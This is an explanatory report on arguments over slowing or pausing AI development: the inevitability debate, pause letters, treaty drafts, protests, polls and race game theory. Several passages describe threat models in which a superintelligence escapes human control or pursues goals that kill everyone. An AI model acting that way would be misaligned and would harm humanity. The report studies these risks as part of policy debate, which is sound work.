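# Arguments that AI development can be slowed or paused

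## The claim that AI is inevitable, and Katja Grace's reply

Researchers, campaigners and, more recently, some AI companies have argued that people can slow or pause AI development, and many of them think people should. Their main worry is that AI systems much more capable than today's could escape human control, or give somebody the means to cause a catastrophe, before anyone has learned how to prevent it. A common reply is that this worry is justified but makes no difference, because somebody will build advanced AI whatever people decide, at roughly the pace that technology and competition set. This report calls that reply the inevitability claim.

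Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, come from a handful of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company makes one by running a learning procedure over an enormous body of data on many thousands of specialised chips. The total calculation this takes is the model's training compute. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and most proposals for restraint define their limits by it.

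The proposals vary widely in strength. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI progress, from cutting funding to halting some kinds of work. In a pause, developers temporarily stop training models above a stated level. A prohibition has no end date and lasts until stated conditions are met. Pacing, a term AI companies adopted in 2026, means advancing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, without halting training.

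"Inevitable" also covers several different claims. It can mean that somebody will build advanced AI eventually, that nothing people do will change when, or that trying to change the date is futile. The first claim does not imply the other two. Everyone dies eventually, but it does not follow that medicine cannot affect the date or that seeing a doctor is pointless. A person might also accept that the date can move and still think the effort futile, because any achievable delay is too short to be worth having.

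### The case for inevitability

The most careful version of the claim concerns only what happens eventually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and restated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that as instruments improve and general understanding grows, even a neglected technology eventually becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom does not treat this as certain, since some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might simply never develop something they could have developed.

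Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify a date. He allows that funding one line of research over another can bring some capabilities sooner, and he regards his view of technology as consistent with a re-run of history in which the Industrial Revolution came at a very different time, or not at all. The conjecture would hold whether people built advanced AI in 2030 or 2230. It does count against a permanent ban on AI while the rest of science continues, because its proviso is about development in general. Better chips, better mathematics and a better understanding of the brain would keep making advanced AI easier to build. That is a real difficulty for a prohibition that lifts only under conditions nobody ever meets, but hardly one for a pause.

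Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue for a much stronger conclusion, that AI is inevitable. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. Their first argument, from history, is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, and ten years later an American and a Frenchman independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. Cortés found irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials among the Aztecs. They estimate that enough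 computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Their second argument, from economics, is that a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that declined to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind the others.

The history is good evidence that no particular inventor is indispensable, but weaker evidence about deliberate restraint, since nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's point-by-point reply, also disputes the convergence. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although they had porters who could have pushed carts. Wheels did reach Mexico in the end, but that supports only a claim about what happens eventually, which is compatible with centuries of delay.

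Barnett and his co-authors concede the point about timing, writing that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" and that only forgoing a transformative technology altogether seems beyond human power. They also ask readers to choose between hastening automation and waiting for others to begin it, which assumes that its timing can change. Drago questions the company's motives, arguing that AI is short of talented people, that Mechanize is recruiting them, and that a belief in inevitability makes recruits easier to find. That is a reason to read the essay warily, but it does not refute it.

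Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion on political grounds. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would keep going, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any meaningful means of enforcement. He adds that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor".

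This is the strongest form of the claim about timing because it depends on competition and needs no theory of how inventions unfold. Amodei allows two exceptions. He thinks "a slight moderation" is possible if the democracies deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, then use part of the resulting lead to build more carefully. He also expects a decent chance that much more significant action will one day be warranted, if stronger evidence of imminent danger appears. His position in January 2026 was therefore a judgement about the enforcement and political will he could see at the time, and either could change.

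The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei had in effect committed to racing and ruled out trying to do much about it. Early in his own essay, Amodei criticises people who think doom is inevitable, because he considers that belief both false and self-fulfilling. The belief that rivals will build AI regardless can also be self-fulfilling, if each developer builds because it expects the others to.

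### Grace's essay

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, had addressed most of these arguments three years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She wrote mainly for people who already feared the technology. By her account, they had spent a decade and a half on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and had found it extremely hard. Yet they dismissed the idea of preventing dangerous machines from being built as unrealistic, because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

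Grace's strongest complaint is that people put enormous effort into alignment despite its great difficulty, but took the existence of a difficulty in slowing AI down as a reason to stop thinking about it. She sees no obvious reason to think that restraining AI developers is much harder than designing a safe version of a machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else builds an unsafe one. She says she could go either way on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI is a good idea, tentatively guesses yes, and insists only that the subject deserves real thought.

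Grace uses "slowing down" to mean any of three things. AI progress in general might slow, for example if funding fell. People and money might move away from the work that leads most directly to danger, for instance from very large models to other projects. Or researchers might halt whole categories of work until they were highly confident that it was safe, which for some systems could mean forever. This broad definition helps her case, but a worldwide halt is much harder to show to be achievable than a fall in funding, and evidence for milder slowdowns does not establish that a halt is possible.

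Grace suspects that much of the fatalism comes from a bad mental habit of treating any force above zero as if it were unlimited. People assume that because there is money in AI, the money is irresistible. They call a rule worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects, and they don't count a delay as a delay unless it could last for ever. She replies that "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities". Her example of how weak economic forces can be is penicillin, which was developed slowly even though nobody was trying to hold it back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

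She also thinks the word "coordination" misleadingly suggests a world government or a treaty that every signatory wants to break. Most coordination is more ordinary. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it would do them no good. People who find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones still don't wear them to work, because it would break convention. Norms about acceptable speech can spread from a small group of believers, because people who break them are punished, and sometimes people who don't join in the punishment are punished too.

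Applied to AI, this gives several routes that need no treaty. If building a dangerous system really is bad for the builder, then good information might do much of the work. If the research acquired a bad name, some people would leave it without being convinced by the arguments. Different countries might pass similar laws because they have similar interests. Grace adds a list of ordinary things people could do, among them persuading funders and chip makers to stop helping, getting laboratories to agree in advance on when they would pause, and restricting the supply of computing power. (She also works through some simple games to show that rivals who fear the same disaster may have no reason to race.)

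The sand comparison is the weakest part of Grace's reply. It works only where people see the option as bad for themselves, and AI developers mostly do not. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and she takes this as a sign that persuading people is not so hard. But it also shows that researchers can believe this and keep working in the field. Amodei, for example, warns of catastrophe but builds AI anyway because he expects that others would if he didn't. Information alone would not have stopped him, but a norm, a law, or some assurance about what others would do might.

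### Has anyone held back a valuable technology before?

Grace disputes the idea that restraint would be radical and unheard of. She lists about ten technologies that she guesses people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. She gives most of them a line or two at most, and they are precedents for rather different things.

Recombinant DNA research is the closest example of a pause. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. No law required it, but researchers broadly complied. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and still barred a few. The US National Institutes of Health made such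 rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 insulin from engineered bacteria was on sale. The general halt lasted about seven months, in a small profession that relied heavily on public money, and it did not prevent a lucrative industry from developing afterwards.

Human cloning has stayed off the market for much longer. Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dave Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* recalls that for the next five years WIRED magazine routinely told readers that human cloning was the future and that they should get used to it. In the magazine, Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, likened a ban to racial discrimination. Almost thirty years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human being. Many countries ban human cloning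 under their own laws, though the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Germline editing, which alters genes that children then pass on, has followed much the same pattern. The known exception came in 2018, when He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in China, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace has this pattern in mind when she says that countries with quite different cultures can arrive at similar caution without a formal agreement.

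Her most striking example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban stemmed from a 1960s trial, after which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. One regulator therefore helped hold back a clearly valuable product for a generation. But it acted after actual patients were harmed, and no rival state stood to gain power by ignoring the ban.

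That last difference is the main objection to the whole list. Few of these technologies promised anything like the commercial and military value of AI, which Amodei puts at trillions of dollars a year. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear energy was easy to restrain because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Cloning, even if perfected, would take decades or centuries to give a country any meaningful advantage, so one generation of abstinence proves little. They argue that AI should be compared with technologies that soon offer something irreplaceable, where the record of restraint looks worse. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, and the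 effort collapsed within five years.

Drago replies that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because whenever people forgo a technology, the theory's defenders can say the technology must not have been decisive. That is only partly fair, since we can judge beforehand whether a technology would give a "quick and overwhelming advantage", and AI looks much more likely to do so than cloning ever did. A better reply is that most of the failures on the Mechanize list were failures to contain something that already existed and was easy to copy, such as a printed book, a machine drawing or a piece of software. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes a vast number of chips, at least for the first developer to reach a given level of capability.

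Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, and both sides cite them. Barnett and colleagues point out that many countries built them despite international efforts, while Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's more impressive feats of coordination. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and many more could have built them. This is decent evidence that humanity can limit how many actors have a decisive weapon, but poor evidence that it can renounce one. A similar limit on AI would do a good deal to prevent misuse by small groups, but very little to prevent a leading developer from losing control of its own system.

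Grace also gives an answer that does not rely on precedent. The objection assumes that advanced AI would be valuable to whoever builds it. If AI systems would probably destroy their makers along with everyone else, their value to those makers is negative, and there is "not some deep economic force pulling us to make them", though people might still build them by mistake. On this view, the value of advanced AI depends on how dangerous it is, and people who disagree about the precedents are often disagreeing about how likely disaster is.

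### How the essay was received

In later forum reviews, AI safety researchers called the essay very influential. One recalled a large shift in strategy around the time it appeared, after which slowing AI became a much more common goal. The same reviewer ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 and thought most of its arguments were good.

Along with the praise, the reviewer had a reservation about how people had used the idea. This reviewer holds that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success, so stopping almost any technology should require a very strong reason. Fear of extinction might be one. But the arguments that had gained ground were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships, and the reviewer thought anyone who accepted those as grounds for a slowdown would have to oppose a great deal of other technology too.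 The reviewer was tempted to ally with people who held such views and thought it probably worth doing, but worried about how hard it is to stay in an alliance without blurring one's own beliefs. Grace had been relaxed about this, arguing that slowing a field takes much less understanding than steering it, so even ill-informed regulation and public dislike would probably slow AI down.

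## The calls for a pause or a full stop

Three months after Grace asked people to think about slowing AI down, others began publicly demanding it. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, on 14 March 2023, and two calls for a halt followed before the end of the month. Campaigners and researchers have since made several more. The calls differ on what should stop, for how long, who should enforce the halt and what should end it.

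### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research and the use of systems already on sale would continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

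During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit and strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but expressed hope that a pause would help build the political will for the rest. The letter did not specify what should happen if the six months ended without protocols in place.

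A footnote lists four precedents: human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious. The FAQs add the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. This is the closest match, because the researchers halted their own work. Gain-of-function research also fits fairly well, since the US government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new review process. Eugenics is an odd choice, because countries gave it up mostly when people came to find it abhorrent, not to wait until it could be done safely.

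The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers whom the institute's staff had consulted on the text. A few early names were false, because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added the names of people who had never seen it. Some real signatories said they agreed only in part. The count is therefore better evidence that the signatories were alarmed than that they agreed on the letter's terms.

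Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cites. Its first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, such as bias learned from their training text. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They said the harms already exist and come from people and corporations deploying automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from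 Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

The Future of Life Institute replied that concern about present harms and concern about future ones are not mutually exclusive. The policies are compatible, since a limit on training does not prevent a law on labour practices. But the critics were also complaining about attention, which is more limited. Mitchell also objected, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested drawing the line by training compute, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could only have estimated where the line lay.

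No company paused. Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023), but their companies kept training larger models.

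Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told the Guardian that September that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. He said many executives had told him privately that they wanted to pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom" with one another. But he thought the letter had achieved more than he had hoped, because it made worrying about AI socially acceptable, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and an upcoming British summit on AI safety.

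On the first anniversary, his colleague Aguirre (2024) was less cheerful in *The Pause Letter*. He welcomed an executive order from President Biden, a declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. But none of these capped the power of new models, and Aguirre concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

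The episode is good evidence that a public appeal without enforcement will not stop competing companies. It provides much less evidence about the letter's second option, a government moratorium, because no government tried one.

### Yudkowsky's demand to shut it down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had spent about twenty years on the dangers of advanced AI, refused to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed. But he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it".

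He was worried about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. He expected that building one under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. The AI could do this without hating people if it had other goals and could use the world's resources to pursue them, and nobody knew how to make an AI care about human beings.

Yudkowsky's case for a long halt rests on the claim that there can be no second attempt. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and correcting them. If a superintelligence had the wrong goals, nobody would be left to correct it, so the safety methods must work the first time they are really needed. He thought the field was nowhere near having such methods. Researchers could not read what was happening inside their models or calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lay, and a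 laboratory might cross one without noticing. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long.

Much of the case for a pause or a full stop depends on how far researchers can learn from weaker systems. If models too weak to kill anyone go wrong in the same ways stronger ones would, developers get many attempts before the critical one. Yudkowsky expects the critical attempt to differ in ways that matter. He scorned OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do much of the safety research.

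Because of this estimate, he called on governments to halt all large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, with no exemption for governments or militaries. They would shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train the most powerful models, and track every such chip sold. They would also cap training compute and lower the cap over the years to offset algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. He would have liked an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but was ready to drop it if it complicated matters. He did not say what would justify lifting the halt, but his argument implies that it would take a method of making superintelligence safe that can be trusted to work on the first attempt.

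The clause on enforcement caused an outcry. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing. Some critics accused him of calling for violence, and some believed he had proposed nuclear strikes. People who shared his general worry objected too. A treaty does not normally authorize attacks on countries that never joined it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent also has much less reason to risk nuclear war than Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

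Yudkowsky replied within two days. He argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had only been open about what his proposal could involve so that people could argue it was too much. He distinguished lawful force by states from violence by individuals, which he did not endorse. He said he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies should be ready to strike a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this beforehand, because unclear commitments had helped to start both world wars. He accepted that attacking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the raid is not a precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed state, the case that frightened his critics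 most. He added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

### PauseAI's treaty

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023 to campaign for a halt, and it now has groups in several countries. Its proposal, as of October 2024, is a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations (PauseAI, 2024). The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to release a model and to begin any training run above a certain size.

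The treaty would forbid training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. PauseAI would count a model as more powerful if it met any one of three tests: more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training compute, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the compute threshold is slightly below GPT-4's own level. The version from PauseAI (2025) no longer names GPT-4 and refers only to "the most powerful general AI systems".

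The threshold for approval is much stricter. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, already had 1.5 billion. Nearly every modern language model would need the agency's permission. But PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* proposes approving certain training runs so that AI safety research can continue.

PauseAI's proposed halt has no fixed end date. It would last until developers knew how to build such systems safely and the public could keep them under democratic control. If the safety problem proved unsolvable, the halt would be permanent. The campaign urges individual countries, especially the United States, to start immediately, but concedes that no country will risk its competitive position for long unless others stop too. It also expects that better chips and methods will eventually let someone train a dangerous model for a few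 thousand dollars, so it suggests limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving hardware. Those limits would apply well beyond the few companies that the 2023 letter addressed.

### From a statement to a draft agreement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which makes a much stronger demand than the institute's first. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. The institute counts 134,015 signatories, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but also former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

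The two conditions specify what would have to be true before work could resume, which the pause letter had left open. The Statement is vaguer about when work would have to stop. It sets no limit on training compute and names no enforcer, so a company could sign it and keep training larger models while maintaining that none of them was a superintelligence yet. That vagueness probably helped attract such a broad group of signatories.

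A month later, four researchers at MIRI supplied the missing detail by drafting a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could admit other states later. The researchers insist that both countries take part and that enforcement be worldwide. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

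The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's and would forbid another training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. People could keep using existing AI models.

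To enforce these limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s elsewhere. The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen would take roughly two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. They would pass 10²² in about a week, so a small secret group could break the lower limit fairly easily but would struggle to break the higher one, which matters most.

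This holds only while methods don't improve, because better algorithms would let developers get more from the same compute. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances frontier AI or would make cheating harder to detect. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting hardware, since it would make some ideas illegal to work on. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as on the chips. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and would disrupt dangerous projects "if needed". The draft thus keeps Yudkowsky's last resort, but in milder language and after several other steps.

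The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues list its drawbacks: the loss of useful AI, the loss of the American lead, leaks of secrets through inspections, losses to industry and investors, and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They think the measures would be technically sufficient if adopted now, but admit that the political will does not exist. Their case does not depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, because they argue that even a 10 per cent chance is far above the risk any government accepts from nuclear power.

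*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes another proposal, which would let companies train large models under audit. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The regulator would have to show danger to stop development, whereas under the MIRI draft development stays halted until somebody shows it is safe. People who expect clear warning signs before a disaster have reason to prefer the audit proposal, but anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a laboratory could cross the threshold into dangerous AI without noticing will not trust it.

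### How much support the demands have

PauseAI works through street protest, lobbying and letters to politicians. Its British director, Joseph Miller, recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that two people came to its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. It held protests in several countries that October, and another in November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting its summit. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people marching past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026 to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause. Tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings that AI might cause human extinction by the end of the decade.

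About 1,000 people then marched to Downing Street on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS' *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. PauseAI called the march its largest rally to date. Turnout elsewhere was lower. In *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), PauseAI Deutschland counted about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, and Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) reports several hundred in Stockholm on 5 December. The crowds have grown steeply but are still small for a movement that wants a treaty among all the world's governments.

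Other groups now make similar demands for different reasons. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable in August 2026, and it organised walkouts across 50 American cities on 20 October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, where some signs were about data centres' water use. Hundreds joined a separate march in London on 5 December, where Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug demanded controls on AI and on the growth of data centres, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the February marchers that "we do not agree on everything" but that they had all concluded AI should slow down, as quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Such an alliance can organise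 a march more easily than it can agree on a treaty, because a limit on training compute would do little for someone whose complaint is a data centre's water use.

Polls show far wider support, though the level depends on how the question is asked. In April 2023 YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69 per cent said yes. The question included the case for a pause but no arguments against it. In the same month, the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and offered a neutral option. In that poll, 51 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it.

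Later poll questions were about superintelligence. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that 60 per cent of respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans in a British poll that YouGov ran with the campaign group Control AI in 2023. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence on conditions and people who would ban it permanently. This result closely matches the position in the Statement on Superintelligence, but it does not measure support for sixteen-chip limits, restrictions on research or airstrikes.

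## Whether a slowdown could be achieved

People who think a slowdown cannot work usually argue, as Amodei did in January, that rivals, above all China, would carry on. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules and norms around it, and that they should not waste their current advantage in computing power. Some supporters of a halt accept much of this, which is why MIRI's draft treaty requires China to take part.

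Two cautious governments might each race only because they expected the other to, so the objection about China could apply even if China isn't reckless. It therefore matters a lot whether each side would still want to race if it knew the other had stopped.

### When racing pays

Grace uses simple games to show that whether AI development is an arms race depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two players each choose whether to build advanced AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. With only these payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race. Each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. Grace then adds a probability, p, that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, in which case both players lose 10.

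Suppose the other player abstains. Abstaining too gives 0. Building costs 1, then gains 10 if the world survives and loses 10 if it doesn't, so on average it is worth 9 − 20p. If the other player builds, abstaining costs 10 either way, through defeat or destruction. Building as well gives −1 − 10p, because two builders take nothing from each other. The best choice therefore changes twice as p rises:

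| Chance of destruction (p) | Best choice if the other abstains | Best choice if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Build | Build |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | Abstain | Build |
| Above 0.9 | Abstain | Abstain |

The middle row is a coordination game, in which each side does best by doing what the other does, so restraint holds if each expects it of the other. The thresholds are calculated from payoffs that Grace acknowledges she invented, so they are not real-world estimates.

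The games are more useful for showing what kind of agreement the players need. At p = 0.15, two racing players lose 2.5 each. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, but each would gain more by breaking it, so the agreement needs penalties. At p = 0.5, neither player wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so each needs only assurance that the other will keep it. With these payoffs, a player should abstain only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will. At p = 0.7, that threshold falls to about 29 per cent.

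In Grace's numbers, extinction and defeat are also equally bad, with a loss of 10 each. If extinction were more than five times as bad as defeat, even a 15 per cent chance of it would turn the arms race into a coordination game. Two people who agree on the odds of disaster can therefore still disagree about racing, if one of them thinks that a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party would be nearly as bad as extinction.

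In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) vary the severity of a disaster in this way. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The better choice for each state depends on four variables: how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad losing control of the system would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, but the surveys covered several kinds of bad outcome, so the figure is rough.

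The model has four possible outcomes. If both states fear disaster enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race. At intermediate levels of fear, they face a coordination game like Grace's, in which either mutual restraint or a mutual race can last. Finally, a leader may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard would probably have lost anyway and sees a small chance of overtaking.

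States have the most reason to race when they are nearly level, because that is when extra speed matters most. In the version of the model where the winner gets everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. A state with a large lead would gain almost nothing by racing, so it has room to be careful. This supports Amodei's idea of keeping a lead and giving up part of it for caution, although a wide lead also makes the laggard more likely to gamble.

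For those evenly matched states, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once each regards losing control as about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would easily meet that threshold. Pausing while a rival keeps racing requires a ratio of about 8.9. Between the two ratios, a state's decision depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too.

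But governments act on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, citing opinion polls, the safety summits and President Biden's executive order, since revoked. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. That is a reason to be more sceptical of the paper's reading of the political trend than of its algebra, which anyone can check. The model also leaves out domestic politics and any third competitor, both of which Roussel and colleagues expect would make a pause harder.

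A state might also benefit from going slowly because its safety work can make its rival's AI safer. Grace built a spreadsheet model that allows for this. In one setting, unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival does no safety work, and a player that works only on safety has no chance of winning. The player should still work only on safety, because half the benefit passes to the rival, and a fairly safe victory by the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. This result depends on the rival using the research, which is more likely if the work is published and easy to adopt.

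### Checking that others have stopped

Whether an agreement relies on trust or penalties, each party needs a way to verify that the others are keeping it. A limit on training compute makes this easier because compute depends on physical things that inspectors can count. Peter Barnett of MIRI points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. Tracking new chips as they leave the factory would be much easier than finding those already sold.

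Algorithmic progress would weaken a fixed legal limit on training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100 times the legal limit today, it would fit under the limit in about four years at the slowest of those rates and in just over one year at the fastest. This range is too wide to predict how long a fixed limit would last.

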